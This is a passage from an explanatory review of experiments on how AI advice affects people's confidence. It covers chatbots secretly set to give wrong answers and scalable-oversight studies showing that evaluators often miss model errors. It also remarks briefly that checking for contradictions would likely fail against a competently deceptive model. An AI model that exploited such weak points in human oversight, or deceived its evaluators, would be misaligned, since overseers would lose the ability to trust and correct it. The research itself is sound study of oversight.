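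ChatGPT made test-takers less overconfident about individual answers, because it raised their accuracy more than their confidence. Weighting average confidence on right and wrong answers by how often each group was right gives an overall confidence of about 85% with ChatGPT and 75% without. Accuracy was 67% with ChatGPT and 49% without, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 18 points and 27 points respectively.

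Discrimination was also about equally poor in the two groups, although Dolan presents poor discrimination as a feature of working with AI. Rahnev found that the ROC area tends to rise as a task gets easier, so similar areas could hide slightly worse discrimination among ChatGPT users, who scored higher.

Study 2 also has weaknesses. The preprint says that the researchers split the sample into two groups, but not whether they did so at random. According to RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025), the published paper describes the study as a "randomized replication". The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the people who rushed scored badly, as seems likely, removing them probably made the unaided group look less overconfident than it was. The exclusions therefore would not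 explain why the unaided group overestimated as much as the ChatGPT group.

The unaided participants in the two comparison samples scored about the same, 9.45 and 9.7, but their average guesses of their scores appear to differ by almost three points. The larger overestimate among ChatGPT users in Study 1 may therefore come from differences between the studies. Fernandes and colleagues describe the increase in bias as "less pronounced" in Study 2, but in their model, the ChatGPT users had a slightly lower bias than the unaided group.

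The idea that ChatGPT separated performance from self-knowledge still has some support. According to the Study 2 model, a person who scores 13.3 without AI overestimates their score by about 2.3 points, compared with about 3.2 for a person who scores the same with ChatGPT. People who score that high alone are better at logic than most, and they also judge themselves somewhat better. ChatGPT raised average participants to that score without giving them the better judgement. But this comparison is between different kinds of people, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse at judging their own work.

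Other work has found that AI help does worsen calibration. Participants in *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among those with no support.

### A randomized test with yes/no questions

The experiment by Sun and colleagues gives clearer evidence that AI answers can increase overconfidence. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. Everyone answered ten yes/no questions from a pool of 2,000, which the researchers had built by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, a question might require combining the facts that a person lives in Kyoto and that Kyoto is in Japan.

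Before revising their first answers, one group saw a model's answer, another saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new. The model was GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, chosen at random. The payment scheme rewarded people for stating their true confidence.

| Group | Accuracy, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
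| No help | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The gap more than doubled in both groups that received help and barely changed in the control group. It increased most in the group that saw the models' confidence. The models were overconfident on these 2,000 questions, with GPT-4o averaging 94% confidence and 68% accuracy, and o1 averaging 96% confidence and 81% accuracy.

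Two details of the study affect how far these figures can be trusted. First, the researchers analysed 1,161 of the 1,364 people who finished, excluding those who seldom reported confidence of at least 50%. This makes sense for yes/no questions, because anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch, but it raised starting confidence by about four points. Second, participants who saw the models' confidence began giving their first answers faster as the experiment went on, perhaps because they knew help was coming. This could have lowered their starting accuracy and made the improvement look bigger. Comparing only the final answers avoids that problem. Participants who saw the model's answer ended 3.8 points more accurate and 8.5 points more confident than the control group. Those who also saw its confidence ended 4.7 points more accurate and 15.3 points more confident than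 the control group.

When people's initial confidence on a question was below the median, seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and the overconfidence gap by 7.0 points. Neither changed much when initial confidence was above the median.

On questions where people were unsure, the model was right about 77% of the time when it stated more than 90% confidence, but only 50% of the time when it stated less. Participants who saw only the answer couldn't tell these cases apart. Their confidence rose by about 16 points in the first case and 15 in the second, calculated by adding the published effects on accuracy and overconfidence. Their accuracy rose by 15 points in the first case but fell by about 4 in the second. Answers with lower stated confidence therefore accounted for nearly all of the added overconfidence on these questions.

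Participants who also saw the model's confidence took some account of it. On the same questions, their own confidence rose by about 30 points when the model's confidence was higher and 20 points when it was lower. In the lower-confidence cases, the answers were right half the time, so a 20-point rise was still far too large, and participants' overconfidence gap grew by about 23 points.

The LSAT and yes/no results differ partly because AI help raised accuracy more on the LSAT problems. ChatGPT raised accuracy there by 18 percentage points, enough to keep up with the rise in people's guesses of their scores. The models in the yes/no experiment raised accuracy by only 6 or 7 points, less than the rise in confidence. Unaided participants were also very overconfident on the LSAT problems but only slightly overconfident in the yes/no experiment.

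If people's guesses about their scores depend mainly on what they expect from ChatGPT, as the predictions in Study 1 suggest, the LSAT participants would have overestimated their scores by more with a less accurate chatbot. Testing this requires an assistant whose error rate the experimenters control.

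## Experiments that make the AI's advice wrong

Trusting a chatbot that is usually right is sensible, but it will sometimes leave a careful person confident and wrong. Two teams tested whether people's confidence follows the quality of the advice by controlling when the advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave randomly made one chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others, which allows a fair comparison between good and bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model almost always got wrong, so their results cover only bad advice. Both papers are preprints from 2026.

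Shaw explains his design in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026). He thinks experimenters should control only the chatbot's accuracy on the question at hand, leaving people free to choose whether to open it, what to ask and whether to believe it. Printing an "AI answer" beside a question removes most of those choices.

### A chatbot that was right or wrong at random

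Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When someone asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. The model behaved normally on any other subject.

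Participants asked for the chatbot's help on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. As noted earlier, accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right, 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, and 45.8% for people working alone. The first two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

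The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused errors, because many people would probably have given its wrong answer anyway. If the faulty chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people didn't consult it, the whole 14-point drop in accuracy comes from the 53% of puzzles where they did, which makes the drop about 27 points on those puzzles. So out of every 100 consultations that produced wrong advice, about 80 ended with the person giving the chatbot's wrong answer, but the chatbot caused only about 27 extra errors.

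From the overall confidence ratings, the overconfidence gap for people working alone was

$$65.3 - 45.8 = 19.5 \text{ points}$$

For people with the chatbot, if right and wrong advice were equally common, it was

$$77.0 - \frac{71.0 + 31.5}{2} \approx 25.8 \text{ points}$$

The chatbot therefore added about six points to a gap that was already large.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave presents the main findings together, saying that people with a faulty chatbot do worse than they would have alone and are more confident. In this experiment, the two findings come from different sets of puzzles. Accuracy fell only on the puzzles with wrong advice, while the confidence rating covered all seven puzzles, including those on which the chatbot had helped.

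Comparing people who happened to get more or less bad advice gives better evidence of misplaced confidence. Each additional faulty puzzle lowered a participant's expected score by about 5.6 percentage points (the 39.5-point difference between right and wrong advice, divided by seven puzzles). Confidence fell by only about 1.1 points per faulty puzzle, which does not differ significantly from zero. The largest fall within the 95% interval is 2.9 points, about half the fall in expected score.

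### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny and treats it as their own. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person gives part of the work to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. The distinction is part of a larger theory that adds AI, as "System 3", to psychology's fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), but the results about confidence don't depend on that theory.

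In Shaw and Nave's pooled data from 1,372 people, participants who consulted a faulty chatbot adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, which the researchers call surrender. Participants rejected its answer and solved the puzzle correctly 19.7% of the time, which the researchers call offloading. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

These labels describe a state of mind, but the researchers inferred them from answers. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, got the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. Even someone who ignored the chatbot and solved the puzzle would count as having offloaded.

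The same problem affects the results on individual differences. In the first experiment, participants with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice. They may have examined the advice more critically, or just found the right answer themselves more often. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. This link is harder to explain by differences in ability, because trust had little correlation with intelligence scores.

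### Time limits, rewards and feedback

The next experiment tested whether people rely on the chatbot more when they are rushed. Its 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% on the puzzle without AI and from 52% to 39% on the others. When people consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice, they followed it about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

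The effect was clearest among the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice. Under time pressure, they solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 12% when it was set to be wrong.

This experiment measured reliance better than confidence. Participants gave one confidence rating for the whole session, and everyone had AI for nearly all of it, so there is no unaided group's rating to compare with. The design therefore could not show that access to AI inflates confidence, although Shaw and Nave later cite the experiment as part of a pattern in which it does.

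Their third experiment could, because its 450 participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Each participant again did one puzzle without AI. The table combines all participants and assumes that right and wrong advice were equally common. It uses one confidence figure for both kinds of advice because the ratings did not differ significantly between them.

| Puzzle | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap |
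|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 52.7% | 77.5% | 25 points |
| Chatbot set to be right | 74.4% | about 82% | 8 points |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 37.7% | about 82% | 44 points |
| All puzzles with the chatbot | 56.1% | 82.2% | 26 points |

On average, the chatbot barely changed the overconfidence gap, because accuracy rose almost as much as confidence. But the gap was much smaller than without AI when the advice was right, and much larger when it was wrong. With wrong advice, people were less accurate than without AI and more confident, which is the combination Nave described. The unaided figures are less certain because they come from one puzzle per person, and using the chatbot on other puzzles may have influenced how people felt about that one.

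People could still partly tell their better answers from their worse ones, but they were no less confident when the chatbot had misled them. Among puzzles with the same kind of advice, each 10-point increase in confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of being right. At that rate, if answers given with 60% confidence were right 45% of the time, answers given with 90% confidence would be right about 60% of the time.

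This third experiment also tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the incorrect advice, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they hadn't become suspicious of all advice.

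Rewards and feedback also helped people without the chatbot:

| Accuracy | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and about 19 points in the group with rewards and feedback. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that rewards and feedback protected people from bad advice beyond making them better at the puzzles. Some of the extra rejections probably came from people who now solved the puzzle themselves and noticed that the chatbot's answer differed from theirs.

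Monetary rewards and feedback narrowed the overconfidence gap. Accuracy on the puzzles with AI rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, while confidence did not reliably change. Because the group received both, the experiment can't show which helped. Other remedies, such as having people answer before they see the AI's advice, need separate tests.

### Film questions and the option to say "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments did not measure whether people would have preferred to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline any of six questions about films. One question was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models are likely to invent them.

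The assistant was Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model, though participants never saw its name. In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond about a tenth of the time. The later studies showed one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically.

Studies 2 to 4 also randomly assigned some participants to play for small stakes. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The figures below are averages without and with AI.

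| Study | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | not reported | not measured |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | not reported | not measured |
| 2, no stakes | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| 2, stakes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| 3, no stakes | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | not measured |
| 3, stakes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | not measured |
| 4, no stakes | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | not measured |
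| 4, stakes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | not measured |

In every study, "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared when AI was available. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so they must have got some questions wrong that they could have answered correctly alone.

Without stakes, the groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have scored by copying every AI answer. Marcoccia and colleagues describe all 18 stored answers as incorrect, but one was that the turtle in *Momo* is green, which their own key accepts. Another was that the football team's shirts are white with blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Copying every answer would therefore give a score of roughly 6% to 11%, depending on whether the researchers marked the shirt answer correct.

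Only Study 2 measured confidence, so only its figures show how confidence and accuracy changed in the same people. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) combines figures from different studies. It reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures pool the no-stakes groups of Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2. In the Study 2 group with those confidence figures, "I don't know" answers fell only from 17% to 1%, because fewer people declined to answer to begin with.

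### How stakes changed the results

In Study 2, stakes narrowed the overconfidence gap among people with AI from 66 points to 56. Without AI, the gap stayed below 5 points with or without stakes. With stakes, people with AI asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Their confidence barely fell, so the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy improved.

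Still, people with AI answered far too often. In the stakes group they got about 81% of the questions wrong, so under the payment rule they would have lost an average of 38 cents over the six questions. People without AI would have lost about 7 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Before running Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that stakes would make people decline questions more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They made the same prediction for Studies 3 and 4, and it failed in all three. In Study 3, where a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference well within what chance could produce.

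That comparison depends on whether the effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. Putting money at risk raised the rate of declining from 32% to 41% without AI and from about 2% to 8% with it, which is a smaller increase in percentage points but a much larger one in relative terms. Neither measure gives good evidence that AI made people indifferent to the stakes. But people with AI who had money at risk still declined far less often than people without AI who had nothing to lose.

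### Confidence in an answer nobody gave

The confidence figures in Study 2 need checking because people without AI declined 17% of the questions, and it isn't clear what their confidence ratings mean for those. The researchers asked "How confident are you about your answer?" after every question and averaged each person's ratings. In their methods, they don't mention excluding declined questions. Someone who wrote "I don't know" might have chosen 0 because they had no answer, or 100 because they were certain they didn't know.

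Average confidence on the answered questions was at least 41 points higher with AI, whether the declined questions all received a 0 or all received 100. The averages were about 36 without AI and 77 with it in the first case, and about 15 and 76 in the second. It is less certain that the unaided group was well calibrated. The gap between its confidence and accuracy on answered questions could be as small as 2 points, but if people rated their declined answers highly, the group was underconfident by about 18 points.

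Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" disappeared because having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. These ratings also fit another explanation, that people may keep the same threshold but pass it more often because the AI has made them more confident. Someone who answers whenever they feel at least 50% confident will decline many questions when their average confidence is 30%, and very few when it is 76%.

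The large rise in confidence could explain the drop in "I don't know" answers without any change in the threshold. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether people with AI are still less likely to decline than equally confident people without it. The published averages don't allow this comparison, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave the question open.

### Was it unreasonable to trust the chatbot?

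Participants in both sets of experiments had good reason to expect useful advice. Suppose an assistant is right on 76% of questions, and a user who knows this copies its answers and reports 76% confidence in each. She is perfectly calibrated. If an experimenter picks only the questions that the assistant gets wrong, the user will still report 76% confidence but get every question wrong. The 76-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy comes from the selection of questions, not from any fault in her judgement.

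The film participants' average confidence with AI was almost exactly 76, so the size of their gap doesn't show that people trust chatbots too much in everyday use. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to two current models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both gave answers that the key accepts to all but the one about the vehicle. Someone who copied either model's answers would have scored 83%, three times what people scored alone.

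Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they wanted to isolate what people do when an answer is available, not to estimate how accurate AI is. They also argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The first point is sound, but the second confuses what the researchers knew with what the participants knew. Delegating to a tool can be sensible if it seems reliable, even when it turns out not to be.

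In IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro says that people usually move only part of the way towards another person's advice, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The comparison is loose, because much of the research on human advice uses numerical estimates, which people can adjust partway. Someone who vaguely remembers a red uniform and reads that it was yellow has to choose one or the other.

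The effect of paying for accuracy is better evidence that some of the trust was careless. With money at stake, participants in Studies 2 and 3 asked for the chatbot's advice less often and got more answers right. Payment doesn't change how reliable a chatbot is, so people who copied it because it was their best guess should have copied it just as readily when paid. Some may have looked up answers elsewhere; the researchers did not record whether they did. But at least some of the copying seems to have been for convenience, since a few cents were enough to reduce it.

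The puzzles also gave people a fair chance to catch the error, since participants needed only a little checking to see whether the chatbot was right, as Shaw told The Capitol Forum. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can work out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Skipping that check may still be reasonable when people have good reason to trust the chatbot and the puzzle doesn't matter. Nave said on the same call that "it makes sense to surrender" to an AI that is right.

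Even reasonable trust creates a problem for an evaluator who uses her confidence to decide what to recheck. In the third puzzle experiment, she could not have used the item-by-item ratings to identify the puzzles the chatbot got wrong. Shaw worries about longer use, in which he expects people who have seen AI do well at structured work such as coding to carry that trust over to tasks where it fails more often. Neither team's one-session experiments could test this.

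## People judging a model's answers by questioning it or searching the web

People in the puzzle and film experiments could check the chatbot's advice, but checking wasn't their job, as it is for evaluators. Evaluators usually know that the model makes mistakes, have a few minutes to spend on each answer, and can question the model or look things up. These advantages might keep their confidence in line with their accuracy.

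### Cross-examining an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at the AI company Anthropic. It used *sandwiching*, a design the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and their results are then checked by experts or, as in this study, against an answer key. The design imitates overseeing a model more capable than its overseers, while the results can still be checked.

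Participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options. One set, MMLU, consists of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. They could ask the assistant anything and reset the conversation to wipe its memory. With each answer, they chose one of five confidence levels from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%.

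Five people worked on each task. The researchers dropped one person from each task because that person did far better unaided than the other four, and better than the model. The remaining four answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU confidence | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 54% | 48.6% | 38% |
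| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | – | 59.2% | – |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | – | 66.9% | – |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 80% | 76.8% | 75% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, by 26 points against 18 on MMLU and by 37 against 28 on QuALITY. Because they had been underconfident on their own, this left their confidence only about 5 points too high on MMLU and close to their accuracy on QuALITY.

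Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error as the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the five confidence levels. With the model's help, calibration got worse on MMLU, where the error rose from 6 to 12 points, and better on QuALITY, where it fell from 17 to 7. Participants saw the right answer after every question, unlike real overseers, and this may have helped them learn how far to trust the assistant.

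The researchers also combined the four participants' answers into a group verdict by multiplying the probabilities they had given to each option. On MMLU, the group verdict reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and 81% of those verdicts were right. About 16 of the group's 22 errors were therefore made at maximum confidence. On QuALITY, about 11 of its 14 errors were. A supervisor who rechecked only the less certain verdicts would have missed most of the mistakes. Multiplying the probabilities treats the four people's judgments as independent, but they had all questioned the same model and could easily share its mistakes.

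One conversation shows how careful questioning can fail. The participant had to say which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. They asked the model about the experiment in general, reset the conversation, and then asked about two of the options as separate true-or-false questions, resetting again between them. The model had already named democratic leadership as the most productive, and it rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership. The participant chose "democratic". Asking again after a reset exposes made-up answers that change each time, but not a mistake the model makes consistently.

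### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues and found reason to doubt the original team's view that such questioning strategies had helped. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The pattern was stronger in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a better model. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

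They suggest that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. The evidence for this is indirect. People presumably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway, so the correlation between asking more and answering wrongly doesn't show that questioning the model was useless.

A rough calculation makes the suggestion more plausible. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers and get a quarter of the other 57% right by luck. Now suppose they keep the answers they know and copy the model's answers to the rest, and that the model is right on 57.2% of those. Their accuracy would be

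$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people half-know many things and models often fail on the same questions as people. But it shows that participants could have reached that score without any skill at spotting the model's errors. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the participants' score. There they could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the story, so checking may explain some of the difference.

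More generally, if an evaluator knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $a$ of the others, her accuracy is $k + (1-k)a$. If the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows, she beats it by $k(1-a)$. With $k$ at 0.43, she beats a model that is right 57% of the time by 18 points, but one that is right 95% of the time by only 2. Even 2 points is optimistic, because a model that knows more will make a smaller share of its mistakes on questions the evaluator can answer herself. *Confirmation Bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), a shorter conference version of the work, therefore concludes that the strategy gives no meaningful oversight as models become more capable.

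The extreme case is an evaluator who defers every time. Take 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, and compare her with an evaluator who checks the answers imperfectly:

| Evaluator | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% |
| Checks, and catches half the errors | 25 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 94.5% |

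The evaluator who accepts every answer has the higher accuracy, although the same answers would be accepted without her. If she reports 95% confidence each time, she is also perfectly calibrated, because the model is right 95% of the time. Her ROC area of 0.5 and error-catch rate of zero would show that she is not distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The model gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so an evaluator who accepts them all is 95% accurate. An evaluator who checks the answers and catches half the errors beats that score only if she rejects fewer than about 2.6% of the right answers. If a missed error does much more harm than a needless second look, she is still the better evaluator at 94.5% accuracy, but a study that reports only accuracy would rank her lower.

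### Questions that people couldn't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see what evaluators can do without knowledge of their own, so they chose difficult subjects: contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each got one two-choice question from each subject. The researchers had already recorded GPT-3.5's answer to every question, and they gave each participant three questions that the OpenAI model had answered correctly and one that it had answered wrongly.

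Participants first gave a probability for each answer on their own. They then questioned GPT-3.5 freely and gave their probabilities again, taking about seven minutes per question. Their instructions included a warning that the assistant was usually but not always right, along with the strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. They could not search the web.

On their own, participants got 55% of the questions right, slightly better than guessing. After talking to GPT-3.5 they got 71% right, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its recorded answers.

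The probability they gave to the recorded answer rose from 53% to 81%. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that works in log-odds, and the plain average was probably a little lower than 81%, which would put it closer to the model's 75% accuracy. People may have judged the model's overall reliability about right, but they had more trouble telling which of its answers were wrong.

The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Participants' log-odds for the recorded answer rose by 1.51 on average when it was right, enough to take someone from 50% to 82%, and by 0.80 when it was wrong, enough to take someone from 50% to 69%. So the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but when the recorded answer was wrong, an undecided person would typically still have ended up favouring it.

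The published counts also show that participants caught 38% of the model's errors: each of the 192 participants faced one wrong recorded answer, and 72 ended up with the right one. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the right recorded answers, or roughly 100. They scored below the model because they lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

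In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. In another 12, participants made a mistake, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people detected the error by drawing out contradictions or piecing together the right answer from what they had learned. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work on a model that deceives competently, or on one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

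The researchers told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect. The bonus depended on whether another AI system could improve its accuracy by imitating a participant's way of questioning, so it didn't directly reward right answers.

### Reading arguments for both answers

The same experiment tested a simple remedy. Before questioning GPT-3.5, half the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. This resembles debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, but it has only one turn.

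Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the recorded answer. Their log-odds for it rose by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others. In an unplanned analysis, they were also more accurate when the recorded answer was wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the rest, but the study found no reliable evidence that the arguments had improved overall accuracy.

Yet their Brier scores were worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. Recchia and colleagues don't state the scale, but the figures fit the version that adds the squared errors for both answers, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.5 to anyone who always says 50:50. They would be implausibly bad on the more common scale from 0 to 1, where someone who is right 69% of the time and always 100% sure scores 0.31. Converted to that scale, they would be about 0.19 and 0.16.

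The people who were better at resisting wrong answers still had worse scores. According to the paper, this happened because the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group without the arguments was more confident in a model that was usually right. In an invented example of this effect, two evaluators each judge four answers, three of which are right.

- The first puts 85% on every answer. She gets three verdicts right and misses the error. Her Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, is $(3 \times 0.15^2 + 0.85^2)/4 \approx 0.198$.
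- The second puts 60% on two of the right answers, and 40% on both the third right answer and the wrong one. She also gets three verdicts right, and she catches the error. Her Brier score is $(2 \times 0.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.4^2)/4 = 0.21$.

The second evaluator's doubts worsen her score slightly on each of the three right answers, and those losses add up to more than she gains on the wrong one. The ranking depends on how often the model is right. If half the answers were wrong and both evaluators behaved as before, the second would do better, scoring about 0.19 to the first's 0.37. The worse Brier scores are therefore a weak argument against showing evaluators both sides, especially if the purpose is to catch rare errors.

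### Twenty minutes of web research

People who can only question a model have no independent source to check it against. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let evaluators search the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks and recorded their screens. The questions covered the same topics as in the first study, but the Lojban questions now asked which of two translations was better.

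For each question, the freelancers gave a probability before getting any help. They then read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second probability. They gave a third after about 20 minutes of research without a chatbot. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

GPT-4 also gave half the freelancers research guidance, which consisted of six questions to look into, each marked with a priority. For a translation that depended on a single verb, the guidance suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two candidate verbs. The guidance didn't help, as freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it were right 74% of the time.

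The guidance may have been poor. The researchers showed subject experts the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, together with the guidance for each. The experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that doesn't identify the error in its own answer will have trouble directing someone else to it.

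Pay made little difference to this result. The first 67 freelancers received a flat $17.50 per question, with a further $100 for explaining their reasoning throughout. The other 39 could earn an extra $15 for nearly every right answer. The guidance group was slightly less accurate than the control group with flat pay (72% against 74%) and about as accurate with the bonus (75% against 74%).

### Growing surer of wrong answers

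The freelancers' research was useful overall. After they had read GPT-4's answer, their research raised the log-odds of the correct answer by about 0.77 in the control group and about 0.56 in the group with guidance. But the freelancers also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, in both groups and under both pay schemes.

Recchia and colleagues plot that rise without giving its size in figures. Their other results do allow an estimate of the whole change from the first probability to the last, which includes the effect of reading GPT-4's answer. Let $r$ be the average rise in log-odds for GPT-4's answer when it was right, and $w$ the rise when it was wrong. A move towards a wrong answer is a move away from the correct one, and GPT-4 was right three quarters of the time. In the control group, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average, and the rise towards right answers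 exceeded the rise towards wrong ones by 0.72:

$$0.75\,r - 0.25\,w = 1.17, \qquad r - w = 0.72$$

Solving these gives $w \approx 1.26$ and $r \approx 1.98$. For the group with guidance, the figures 1.00 and 0.50 give $w \approx 1.25$ and $r \approx 1.75$. The two values of $w$ are almost identical, which agrees with the paper's finding that both groups moved equally far towards wrong answers. These estimates are approximate because the second figure for each group comes from a model with further adjustments. A rise of 1.25 means that a freelancer who started at 50% would typically have been about 78% confident in a wrong answer after reading GPT-4's argument and researching the question for 20 minutes.

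The freelancers' notes suggest how research made them more confident. Many counted finding no contradiction as support for the AI's answer. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the answer, so they could have put it at 100%. Another found the legal question hard to follow and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

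Part of the rise would be reasonable even for an unbiased evaluator. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching turns up a clear contradiction in 30% of the cases where the model is wrong, and never when it is right. Someone who begins at 75% and finds no contradiction should then believe the answer with probability

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

She will correctly raise her confidence on most of the wrong answers too, because most of her searches will miss the error. A rise in confidence on wrong answers therefore doesn't prove bias. But the same calculation shows that when a searcher is unlikely to recognise the error, finding nothing should raise her confidence only a little, and not to anywhere near 100%. To separate bias from reasonable updating, researchers could show some people GPT-4's answer and others an equally persuasive case for the opposite answer, then compare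 what they conclude from the same research.

### Research without an AI answer

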